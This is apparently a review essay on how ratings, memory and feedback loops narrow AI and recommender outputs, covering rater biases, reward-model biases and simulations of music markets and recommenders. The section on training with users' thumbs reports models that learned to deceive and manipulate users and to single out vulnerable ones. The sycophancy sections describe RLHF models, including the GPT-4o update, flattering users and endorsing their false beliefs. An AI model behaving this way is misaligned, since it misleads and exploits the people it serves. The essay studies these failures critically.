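Variance is the right measure because giving every memory the same bonus wouldn't change their order. If the checker's errors are unrelated to the inflation, c is 0, and moving halfway toward the checker's score leaves a quarter of the original variance plus a quarter of the variance of the checker's errors. If c is 1, all the original variance remains and the checker only adds noise. Asadolahi and colleagues call independent errors a necessary condition for correction, but under their formula any c below 1 allows some improvement if the system chooses a suitable value of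 a.

Rescaling all the scores by one rule can't help either, because a right answer and a wrong answer with equal scores would still have equal scores afterwards. When the researchers used the checkers to lower suspicious scores individually, the correlation between score and correctness rose from 0.22 to 0.81 with outside evidence, but only to 0.32 with GPT-5.4.

They then tested a correction in a working agent on 1,534 questions about real databases. For each question, the agent retrieved its four most similar past episodes, wrote a query, graded its own work and stored the result. Their method, called LUCID, lowered a memory's score from 1 to 0 if the query failed, gave inconsistent results, returned nothing when the question expected an answer, or searched for a name that didn't appear in the question. LUCID didn't need the correct answers, and about 90% of the memories it flagged were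 wrong. It can miss many wrong memories and still help, as long as the benefit of demoting those it catches outweighs the harm of demoting good ones by mistake.

The agent answered 52.4% of the questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% with LUCID. LUCID outperformed self-graded memory in both task orders tried, by 1.9 and 3.9 percentage points. Inflated memories therefore took away some of the benefit of memory but didn't make the agent less accurate than it was without memory.

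### Rules that outlive their source

Many systems store general rules instead of past answers, as Gallego's writing assistant did with its judge's criticisms. A rule is short and covers many cases, but a mistaken one can return after it is deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. The agent acts on a bad rule, and the memory bank records the action. When the agent later looks through its records for lessons, it may derive the same rule again.

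Their remedy is to store only records of what happened. The agent writes guidance from these records when a task needs it and discards it afterwards. The researchers tested this with three open models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. After 500 training tasks in each setting, the average success rates on new tasks were 59.9% with temporary guidance, 53.5% with past records alone, 49.0% with stored rules and 49.3% with both records and rules. In four direct comparisons, discarding the guidance instead of keeping it raised success by 3.3 to 28 percentage points.

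The paper's title overstates the harm. A plain agent with no memory of past tasks averaged about 41% in the same settings, so even the banks of rules helped overall. The evidence that errors are reproduced is also indirect. In most of the settings, rules whose ancestors looked harmful were more often harmful themselves, but difficult tasks could make both the earlier and later rules harmful without one causing the other.

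Frequent rewriting can also make memories less useful. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), rewritten memories helped an agent most after about 20 updates on the science tasks. After that, they helped less, and sometimes the agent did worse than it would have with no memory.

### Does a crowded memory predict failure?

Some researchers attribute this kind of decline to growing similarity among the stored entries, which would make the right one hard to find. If so, rising similarity could be an early warning. In *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026) looked for such a warning in 805 saved copies of memory banks from 13 methods. They measured the average cosine similarity between entries, along with 13 other statistics, and checked whether each changed before accuracy fell.

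None of the statistics gave a reliable warning. Average similarity changed no earlier than accuracy did, with a median lead of zero tasks. The distance between each entry and its nearest neighbour did best, changing a median of 50 tasks before accuracy, but the researchers could not rule out chance after correcting for the number of statistics they had tried. In a secondary analysis, counting the entries gave as much warning as this distance did.

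Gupta and colleagues also ran several kinds of bank for 5,000 tasks. Only one failed completely, because it put its entire contents into every prompt. The agent stopped succeeding once those contents exceeded the model's limit of 272,000 tokens (words or fragments of words).

This is weak evidence that crowding is harmless, because each statistic could be compared with a fall in accuracy in at most 18 runs. Also, the study measured whether agents completed tasks, and an agent can keep completing them while giving fewer kinds of answers.

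### A bank ranked by users

None of these experiments directly tests a memory bank that ranks its contents by user ratings. MemBubble's banks contain preferences that users mentioned in conversation, and the scores in the inflation study came from models. The SAP system uses real votes, but Dhanyamraju and Raghav report no results on the quality or variety of the assistants' work. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) built memories from simulated likes, dislikes, copying and comments, and found that existing systems used them poorly. It measured task performance, so the effect on variety is unknown.

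The existing results still make some narrowing likely. Models follow retrieved examples, they give fewer kinds of answers when a preference appears alongside the question, and inflated scores can give bad examples more influence. How fast a bank of examples ranked by users would narrow depends on where the ratings are used, as the quiet and dramatic stories show.

Suppose 55% of readers give a dramatic story a thumbs-up and 45% give one to a quiet story. The bank starts with equal numbers of each, and the assistant copies the style of a stored story picked at random. If only stories with a thumbs-up enter the bank and none are removed, the dramatic share reaches about 61% when the bank is ten times its original size and 71% when it is 100 times its original size. Old stories slow the change, much as reference data does in retraining, so deleting them would speed it up.

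Ranking can narrow the outputs much faster. Suppose the bank holds 50 stories of each kind and the assistant retrieves the four with the highest approval. If each story has one rating, the four come at random from those with a thumbs-up, and on average 55% are dramatic. If each has 100 ratings, all four will almost always be dramatic. More ratings measure the difference between the styles more accurately, so ranking can select only the preferred style even when the difference is small.

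Real banks usually search for similar requests before they use scores, a safeguard that this example leaves out. A popular story about a storm at sea won't affect advice about back pain, and a request for a quiet story may retrieve quiet ones. As with image generators, ratings most influence whatever the request doesn't specify.

A bank used by one person would favour that person's taste, while a shared bank would show the majority's favourites to everyone. In Hu, Zhao and colleagues' *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents did better when they shared knowledge of how to do a task but kept each user's preferences separate. When the agents could also see other users' preferences, their average success was lower with all four models, on both personal-service and coding tasks. A vote on a stored answer mixes these two kinds of information, because people may approve of an answer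 because its method works or because they like its style.

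## Which errors and tastes of the raters does selection strengthen?

Raters may also give a thumbs-up by accident, because a response agrees with them, or because its confident prose makes them trust it too much. The errors they make independently mostly cancel out, but those they share pass into the system, where selection can amplify them.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose readers prefer dramatic stories 55% of the time, but a quarter of them click at random. The random clicks split evenly, so dramatic stories' share of the votes falls to 53.75%. The reward gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15, so selection still favors dramatic stories, but more slowly.

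Reward models tolerate many random errors in their training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports tests of a reward model trained with random labels in place of some or all of the real ones. On a standard test where guessing scores about 50%, the model scored 80% with a quarter of the labels randomised, 76% with half, 72% with three-quarters and 53% with all of them.

Collecting more ratings removes random error but not the errors that raters share. Skobelev and colleagues make this point about rater biases, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) illustrates it with raters whose common working conditions push their judgements the same way on a whole class of prompts, so that one of two equally good answers wins 53% of the time. With 100 comparisons, chance typically moves the result by about five points, which hides the bias. With 10,000, chance moves it by half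 a point, and the reward model learns the bias as if it were a real preference. If the two answers start out equally likely, training with a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.1 would make the model give the favoured answer 77% of the time, and a β of 0.05 would raise that to 92%.

As with stored memories, adding the same amount to every score does not change which answers are selected. An error that raters share therefore matters only if it varies with some feature of the answers, such as their length.

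Random errors can also turn into shared ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that people often have no real preference between two greetings or two routine statements of fact, but pick one because the task requires a choice. Raters short of time may choose by superficial features. If they all use the same shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, the ratings will consistently favor that feature even though the raters had no real preference.

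A large crowd does not correct a mistake that most of its members make. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) cites a warning by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues that polling can amplify shared misconceptions. The memory experiments showed that panels of model judges have the same weakness.

### A taste for the familiar

Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have met before, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters bring this tendency to their comparisons, and call it typicality bias. They model the reward for an answer y as

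r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + ε.

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer. The model learned from an enormous amount of human text, so this probability serves as a measure of how familiar the answer is. The weight α measures how much raters care about familiarity. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two answers to the same prompt.

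Substituting this reward into the best solution to the RLHF objective gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(y)/β).

With an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, the exponent is 6. A phrase that starts out twice as likely as an equally good one ends up 2⁶, or 64, times as likely. A model that at first split its answers 70%, 20% and 10% among three equally good kinds would end up giving the first kind 99.9% of the time.

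When raters prefer familiar answers, equally good answers receive different ratings, so selection no longer preserves their original ratio. Among them, this preference always favours whichever answer the model already produced most.

### How strong is the taste?

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and tested whether the more probable answer got the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from one base model and 0.65 using those from another, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

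*Verbalized Sampling* also tests for the same pattern in four other preference datasets, using five base models. An earlier version of the paper reports that the base model gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. The bias was weakest for summaries that people had judged, at about 52% to 56%. One of the four datasets contains GPT-4's judgements, so it is poor evidence about human taste.

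These figures show that people tend to prefer probable text, but the reason is less clear. Clear, well-organised prose is both more probable and more helpful, and answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity and organisation. Length could also contribute, since the regression on matched pairs didn't hold it constant. The later words of a long answer are often easier to predict because there is more context, and raters like long answers for other reasons.

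The estimates also can't go directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, which is the sum over all its tokens. For answers of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to about 0.003 on the sum. With a β of 0.1, the exponent would then be 1.03, and an answer twice as likely as another would become only 2.04 times as likely. For one-token answers, the average and the sum are the same, so the sharpening could be as severe as in the example of the phrases.

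The pull towards a predictable style can still be strong in long answers, because small differences per token add up. In the HelpSteer pairs, an advantage of one standard deviation in average log-probability multiplied an answer's odds of getting the better rating by at least 1.42. A β of 0.1 raises that factor to the tenth power, or about 33.

### Does typicality bias cause the collapse?

Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias among raters a fundamental cause of mode collapse. Their derivation shows that this bias could cause collapse even if the reward model and the training were perfect. One way to test whether it did so in real models is to check when their outputs narrowed. If the bias were the main cause, most of the narrowing should appear once training on preferences begins.

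The evidence is mixed on when in training variety is lost. In the earlier version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report that an embedding-based measure of variety fell from 22.5% in an untuned 70-billion-parameter model to 5.3% after DPO. Part of that drop came from supervised fine-tuning, which took place between the two measurements. Karouzos and colleagues found that most of the loss in one training route came before any preference tuning, but Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study in which it came during DPO.

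Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured the predictability of stories written by different versions of two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers then used an untuned model from the other family to measure how unlikely each token was. The table shows how much this measure differed between each tuned version's stories and the untuned version's.

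| Family | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | −9.2% | −7.0% |
| Zephyr | −24.9% | −24.0% |

The stories became more predictable to an outside reader before the models had trained on any preference pairs, and DPO did not increase this predictability further. To each family's own finished model, however, the DPO stories were more predictable than the earlier ones for all ten prompts. This suggests that preference tuning moved the stories towards each family's own style more than towards conventional writing in general. For Zephyr, though, the finished model was scoring its own stories, which inflates the difference.

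Nik Khah and Bahreini also used each version as a judge. If tuning on the preference pairs had created a preference for predictable writing, the tuned versions should have chosen the more predictable of two stories more often than the untuned versions did. When the question was which story was better, the best estimates put the increase below one percentage point for every judge. With only ten prompts, the data can't rule out an increase of about five points on the most unequal pairs.

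Ratings could still have played a part at the supervised stage. For example, Karouzos and colleagues' Instruct models were trained on answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had already tuned on human preferences. Any tastes the GPT models had picked up from raters could have carried over into those answers. A direct test would tune two copies of one model on separate sets of preference data of equal quality. The preferred answer would be the more familiar one in most pairs of the first set and in exactly half the pairs of the second.

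For now, typicality bias is a plausible contributor, particularly for short answers, but the claim that it is the main cause has little support.

### Length, confidence and polish

The bias towards long answers is better established. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes earlier work in which long answers were mildly over-represented among the preferred ones, and this grew into a strong link between length and reward. Many reward models also give higher scores to lists, emojis and rich formatting. Such biases have appeared since the earliest reward models, and language models trained against these reward models readily exploit the biases. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that tuning also made their judges more sensitive to the length of a story.

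Raters have some reason to prefer longer answers, which are often more complete. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes several features like length, each of which carries some information about quality and correlates with the others. When training adds length without adding content, length becomes a worse sign of quality. Because the features are correlated, penalizing length alone may push the model towards another one, such as a confident tone or invented supporting details.

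Raters' preferences for individual features can be very slight. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined length, positive sentiment and politeness separately and found weak effects for each, but it warns that together they can amplify bias. Someone auditing the ratings for one feature at a time could easily miss the combined effect.

Confidence is a more serious problem because it can hide factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models produce answers that differed in assertiveness and asked people to mark the errors. Assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people perceived. The study also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference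 data, and *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 finding that reward models favour overconfidence.

Raters can also prefer polished answers that they recognise as artificial. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) had 100 people compare AI-generated answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons, yet preferred them in 60.4%. Participants answered both questions on the same screen, which may have influenced the results. Still, a system that learned from these preferences would move away from the way people on the platform write.

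Some of a reward model's biases come from the pretrained model it is built on rather than from its raters. Christian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured language of agency (roughly, achievement), while those built on Google's Gemma favoured language of communion (roughly, fellowship). The difference persisted even when the preference data and the tuning were identical. A bias in a reward model is therefore not enough to show that its raters had the same bias.

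### When does agreement grow?

Raters also like answers that agree with them. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. This preference can make a model more sycophantic, but it doesn't always.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the condition. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that endorse it and those that don't. Let q be the share that endorse it before tuning, and let M_agree and M_correct be the averages of e^(r/β) over the two groups. After ideal RLHF,

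change in q = q(1 − q) × (M_agree − M_correct) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(r/β) over all the answers. Sycophancy grows if M_agree is larger than M_correct and shrinks if it is smaller.

Rewarding agreement with a mistaken belief raises the model's endorsement of it most, in percentage points, when the model is uncertain. Suppose a model endorses the belief 20% of the time, and agreement earns a reward 0.2 higher than correction, which corresponds to raters preferring agreement 55% of the time. At a β of 0.1, endorsement rises to 65%. If the model had been more certain of the facts and endorsed the belief only 1% of the time, the same reward would raise endorsement to 7%.

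Weakening the KL penalty can turn a fall in endorsement into a rise. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0, while 90% of agreeing answers have a reward of −0.1 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, have a reward of 0.5. Agreeing answers then have a lower average reward than corrections. At a β of 1, endorsement falls slightly, from 20% to 19.7%. At a β of 0.1, the few charming answers dominate the average of e^(r/β), and endorsement rises to 79%, although a developer who checked only average rewards would expect it to fall.

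Agreement can also have a lower average reward than correction even when raters usually prefer it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the average rewards for agreement and correction depends on the average log-odds across pairs that contain one answer of each kind. If agreement wins 55% of the time in nine such pairs and 5% of the time in a tenth, where the correction is excellent, the average log-odds of agreement winning are −0.11, so correction has the higher average reward.

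Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake than to answers that correct it. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer or a doubtful "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated and scored 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the prompts, while the corrections scored higher on most prompts.

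They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. Across all the prompts, the model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it. The scores came from reward models, so the experiment tests the effects of an existing reward and doesn't measure the raters' own bias.

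Shapira and colleagues suggest that this bias may arise partly because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because an independent rater might not share that person's mistake. The researchers did not test this, but it matters for chatbots, where a thumbs-up normally comes from the person who asked.

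Changing the reward can reduce sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues trained a model on true-or-false questions with a reward that favoured answers appearing more often among the model's own attempts than the model had predicted. The reward used neither human ratings nor correct answers. After training, the model abandoned its answer under pressure from the user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Most conversations don't reduce to true or false, so it is unclear how far the method would apply to them.

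### Training on users' thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking trips. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned approval. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, so an average over all users could easily have hidden the problem. Filtering the training data with a model judge helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

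The researchers simulated the users and designed them to be vulnerable, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce but doesn't measure how often it does so. The GPT-4o update came about six months later in a real product, though the behaviour was milder than the worst in the experiment. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

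The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including the new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to memory and fresher data. Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It chose to rely on the test results and the users' responses, and released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, the sycophancy was clear, and on Monday the company began returning users to the earlier version.

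The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI says such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. The expert testers, who did notice something, were applying a different standard.

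OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. For example, suppose the primary reward scores correcting the user 0.3 higher than agreeing, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score agreeing 0.5 higher. If the ratings have a tenth of the total weight, the combined reward is 0.22 higher for correcting. If they have four-tenths, it is 0.02 higher for agreeing, so training now moves the model towards agreement even though neither signal has changed.

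OpenAI's account doesn't prove that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the problem. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and writes that each change "may have played a part". It doesn't report training a version without the ratings, which would have isolated their effect, or measuring how sycophantic the model became. It also says that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but without evidence that it did so broadly. In its first statement, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which fits the later explanation but is no more conclusive. The case is good evidence that a model can please its trial users and pass a company's usual tests while getting worse in a way those tests don't measure.

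### Who leaves the ratings?

Even if every rating is sincere, a system can learn the wrong preferences, because the people who rate its outputs may differ from its users as a whole. When only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, as on Meta's chatbot, small differences in how often people rate have a large effect on whose preferences the system learns.

Suppose 30% of an assistant's users prefer dramatic stories and give a thumbs-up to 3% of the stories they like. The other 70% prefer quiet stories and give a thumbs-up to 1% of the stories they like. If every user sees the same number of stories they like, dramatic stories receive about 56% of the thumbs-up. The system would then favor dramatic stories even though most users prefer quiet ones. Collecting more ratings from the same users would not correct this error.

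Paid comparisons avoid this problem, since a developer can require an answer to every question, but a small team of paid raters can't represent everyone who uses a chatbot. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with comparisons from a team of about 40 contractors. Judgements also vary with culture, expertise, fatigue, the instructions raters receive and the design of the screen, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

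Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to study how raters differ. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, and many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects. The participants scored the models' answers, and the dataset links each score to a profile of the person who gave it. Different groups raised different topics and ranked the models differently, so the choice of raters could affect which model seemed best.

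Some models have also lost the most variety on questions like PRISM's. In their study of Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues found that the finished Think model had lost 78% of the untuned model's variety on PRISM's prompts, compared with 62% on average across all tasks. They attribute this to training on answers from only two other models. Too few perspectives in the training data can therefore have much the same effect as too few among the raters.

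### What a pooled score hides

Pooled verdicts don't show whether every reader mildly prefers drama or some readers always want it and others never do. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of who made each choice, but many preference datasets keep only the pair compared and the verdict.

Methods for cleaning rating data can narrow outputs further. *RLTHF* (2025) treats a rating as a probable mistake if it contradicts a reward model trained on all the ratings. It reversed 25% of the human verdicts in a widely used dataset of conversations and 20% in a dataset of summaries. With these reversals, the tuned model beat its starting version 55.7% of the time on the conversations, up from 51.0%, and 60.2% of the time on the summaries, up from 59.4%.

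Many of the reversed verdicts were probably real mistakes, which would explain the improvement. But if 70 of 100 readers always choose dramatic stories and the other 30 always choose quiet ones, the same procedure could reverse every choice the 30 made. The cleaned data would then show unanimous support for drama. An average win rate wouldn't reveal the harm, because it can rise while the model gets worse for a minority.

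A consistent minority can also be right. If 30 of the 100 raters are doctors who recognise dangerous advice, pooling the ratings handles their objection like a difference in taste, and a small β then removes almost all of its influence.

### Faults that only users notice

Developers need ratings despite these problems. OpenAI still describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users make requests that no test designer thought of, and they know things developers don't, such as whether the code ran or the advice suited their situation. In the GPT-4o case, user feedback after the launch helped expose the problem within days, although user feedback had probably helped cause it.

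Developers can investigate a user's complaint, find out what failed and write a test for that fault. Or they can add the complaint to a reward and train the model to reduce complaints, which might make its answers better or more flattering. Investigating is slower, but it lets someone judge whether the user was right before the model changes.

How informative a rating is also depends on what the user can check. Hosking and colleagues found that people's preference scores reflected most kinds of error fairly well but gave too little weight to factual mistakes. A traveller will notice if an assistant books the wrong date, and a thumbs-down there provides information that is hard to get any other way. A thumbs-up for a confident explanation of how two medicines interact is much weaker evidence, because most users who could judge the explanation wouldn't have needed to ask for it.

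## What happens when earlier outputs shape the next ratings?

In a running feedback loop, people can rate only what the system shows them, and the outputs and ratings they see can change what they like. Their ratings are therefore not independent evidence of what they like, although most of the calculations so far treat them that way.

### Ratings of what people happened to see

Suppose 90% of the stories an assistant shows are dramatic, and readers give a thumbs-up to 55% of the dramatic stories they see and 45% of the quiet ones. Dramatic stories then collect about 92% of all thumbs-up. A system that counts thumbs-up would treat this as overwhelming demand for drama, although nearly all of the gap comes from how often each kind of story was shown. Dividing each kind's thumbs-up by the number of times it was shown recovers the 55% and 45%. This requires a record of what people saw, and it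 gives no figure for a story that nobody saw.

Luck can also create a lasting hit. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new visitor downloads one of them with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. The shares eventually settle, but every final split is equally likely, so in half of all runs one song ends up with more than three-quarters of the downloads. Anyone who saw only one run might think the more popular song was better.

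### Eight histories of the same songs

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran several copies of the same music market in parallel to separate luck from quality. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website popular with teenagers. Participants picked a song from a menu, rated it from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it. About a fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

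All the worlds started with zero downloads, the same songs and similar people. Downloads were spread more unequally across songs in every world than among the participants who saw no counts, and different songs became hits in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group without counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

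The worlds would have differed somewhat by chance, since each had only about 700 participants and, in the first of two experiments, about 17 downloads per song. To estimate how much, the researchers randomly split the group that saw no download counts into halves of about 700 people, 1,000 times, and measured how much the halves differed. The worlds with visible counts differed more than the halves did, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap.

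In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a random order. In the second, the worlds with counts listed the songs from most to least downloaded, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. However, women and girls made up 36% of participants in the first experiment and 74% in the second, so the comparison between the experiments is less reliable than the comparisons within each one.

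Visible counts can have this effect without changing anyone's taste, because people may click on popular songs first and never reach the others. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later study by Salganik and Watts with 12,207 participants, tested false counts that reversed the songs' real popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversed ranking did not hold for the market as a whole.

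*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* examines when an inferior option keeps an early lead, which depends on how people follow the crowd. Suppose a share f of readers always pick whichever style is ahead, and the rest choose a dramatic story over a quiet one 55% of the time. If quiet stories lead early, dramatic stories win 0.55 × (1 − f) of the choices. This is more than half if f is below one in eleven, so dramatic stories overtake. If f is 20%, dramatic stories end up with about 44% of the choices when quiet stories lead early and 64% when dramatic ones do.

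### One random vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested the effect of a visible rating more directly. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments on a news-sharing site an upvote, a downvote or no vote. UPI (2013) reported that the comments went on to receive more than 10 million views and 308,515 ratings. Because the first vote was random, comment quality can't explain any later difference between the groups.

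The next person to see a comment with an added upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than a comment without one, so a 5% chance of an upvote would rise to 6.6%. The effect persisted, and these comments finished with scores 25% higher on average. An added downvote attracted more downvotes, but other users also corrected it with upvotes, and the two reactions cancelled out. According to MIT News, added upvotes attracted more upvotes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

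In their *Science* paper on social influence bias, Taylor and his co-authors (2013) followed the same users over many comments to check whether the added votes changed people's opinions or only changed who voted. The added votes made people vote more often, but the researchers found little sign that they attracted a different kind of voter. Within groups of similar users, the proportion of upvotes changed, so at least part of the effect came from changed opinions.

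The size of the effect may differ on other sites. Watts, one of the researchers behind the song experiment, asked whether the preference for positive votes was specific to the news site. Private chatbots differ from that site because users normally don't see one another's thumbs-up. A shared memory bank such as SAP's is more similar, because assistants receive a memory's trust score before they vote on it. An early vote there could influence later ones if language models respond to a visible score as people do.

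### Recommenders that learn from their own recommendations

A recommender system can create a feedback loop without showing any ratings, because it learns from the choices people make among its suggestions. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this with 100 users and ten new items in each of 100 rounds. Each user's tastes were fixed, so any change in behaviour came from what the system showed them.

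In each round, a user estimates how much they would enjoy each item, multiplies the estimate by n^(−0.8), where n is the item's place in the recommended list, and chooses the item with the highest result. To be chosen over the first item, the tenth therefore needs an estimate about 6.3 times as high. Users never choose the same item twice, and the system mixes new items into the list to represent things people find for themselves.

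Chaney and colleagues compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one, which is given every user's true enjoyment of every item. They measured the similarity between two users' choices by dividing the number of items both had taken by the number that either had taken. If two users have taken 50 items each and share 20, the result is 20/80, or 0.25. Because people with similar tastes should make similar choices, the researchers then subtracted the same pair's figure under ideal recommendations, leaving only the similarity that the users' tastes don't justify.

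When the recommenders trained once, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. When the recommenders retrained every round on all past choices, all except the random one raised similarity above the ideal, and it kept rising without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users who enjoyed their items less than they would have under ideal recommendations also tended to have become the most like their nearest neighbour. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting past choices differently could reduce similarity and increase enjoyment. A common way to do this is to give a choice more weight if the system was unlikely to show the item, much like dividing approvals by showings in the story example.

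Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation from the published description and got similar results over 400 runs, compared with ten in the original. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) replicated it with a slightly different and equally reasonable definition of homogenisation. This required changing one line of code among hundreds, but the conclusions changed sharply. In the original, every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did, which was no longer true under the new definition.

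One reason for caution about the original measure is that Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one most similar according to the recommender, and such users tend to receive similar lists. But when the researchers paired users at random, every recommender except the random one still increased similarity, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend entirely on the pairing.

### More variety for each person, less for the crowd

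People can broaden their own choices while the choices of the whole population narrow. Suppose four readers each read only their favourite genre, and the genres are all different. A recommender then leads three of them to spend half their reading time on thrillers, the fourth reader's favourite. Those three now read two genres instead of one, but thrillers make up 62.5% of everything the group reads. The effective number of genres, which is one divided by the chance that two randomly chosen reads share a genre, falls from 4 to about 2.3.

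Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found this pattern in a simulation based on the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories. After six months of real data, the simulation chose what people bought for the next 24 months but kept the real dates and quantities. For each purchase, the shopper picked from the recommender's list of 20 categories with probability η, the adoption rate. Otherwise, they chose from a set of 40% generally popular categories, 40% they had often bought before and 20% that were new to them. The recommender retrained every month.

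The researchers measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of them. As η rose from 0 to 1, the average coefficient for individual shoppers fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender. Medium and heavy buyers accounted for most of this gain in variety. The coefficient for all purchases together rose for most recommenders, by up to 28%. The exception was NeuMF, the most accurate recommender tested, which kept collective variety near its original level.

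In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues added music-listening data from Last.fm, tested a partly different set of recommenders, and tracked the simulations month by month. The table shows how the final results changed as people relied more on recommendations.

| | Amazon, 2025 paper | Amazon, 2026 paper | Last.fm, 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,191 | 1,021 | 366 |
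| Variety for each user | Rose | Changed mildly | Rose sharply |
| Collective variety | Fell with most recommenders | Generally fell | Changed little |
| Similarity between users | From 33% lower to 110% higher | More than doubled with three recommenders | At most about 15% higher |

In the monthly figures, however, individual variety fell over time at every adoption rate, on both datasets. Heavier use of recommendations gave users more variety at the start but didn't stop the decline. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains in individual variety were illusory.

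This conclusion goes too far. At the end of the Last.fm simulations, users who relied on recommendations still had more varied listening than users who ignored them, so the recommendations increased variety within the simulation. Variety also declined over time when η was 0 and nobody followed recommendations, so the recommenders can't be the only cause. The assumed behaviour of the users may explain much of the decline. When they choose for themselves, 80% of their options are items that are already popular or that they have already bought.

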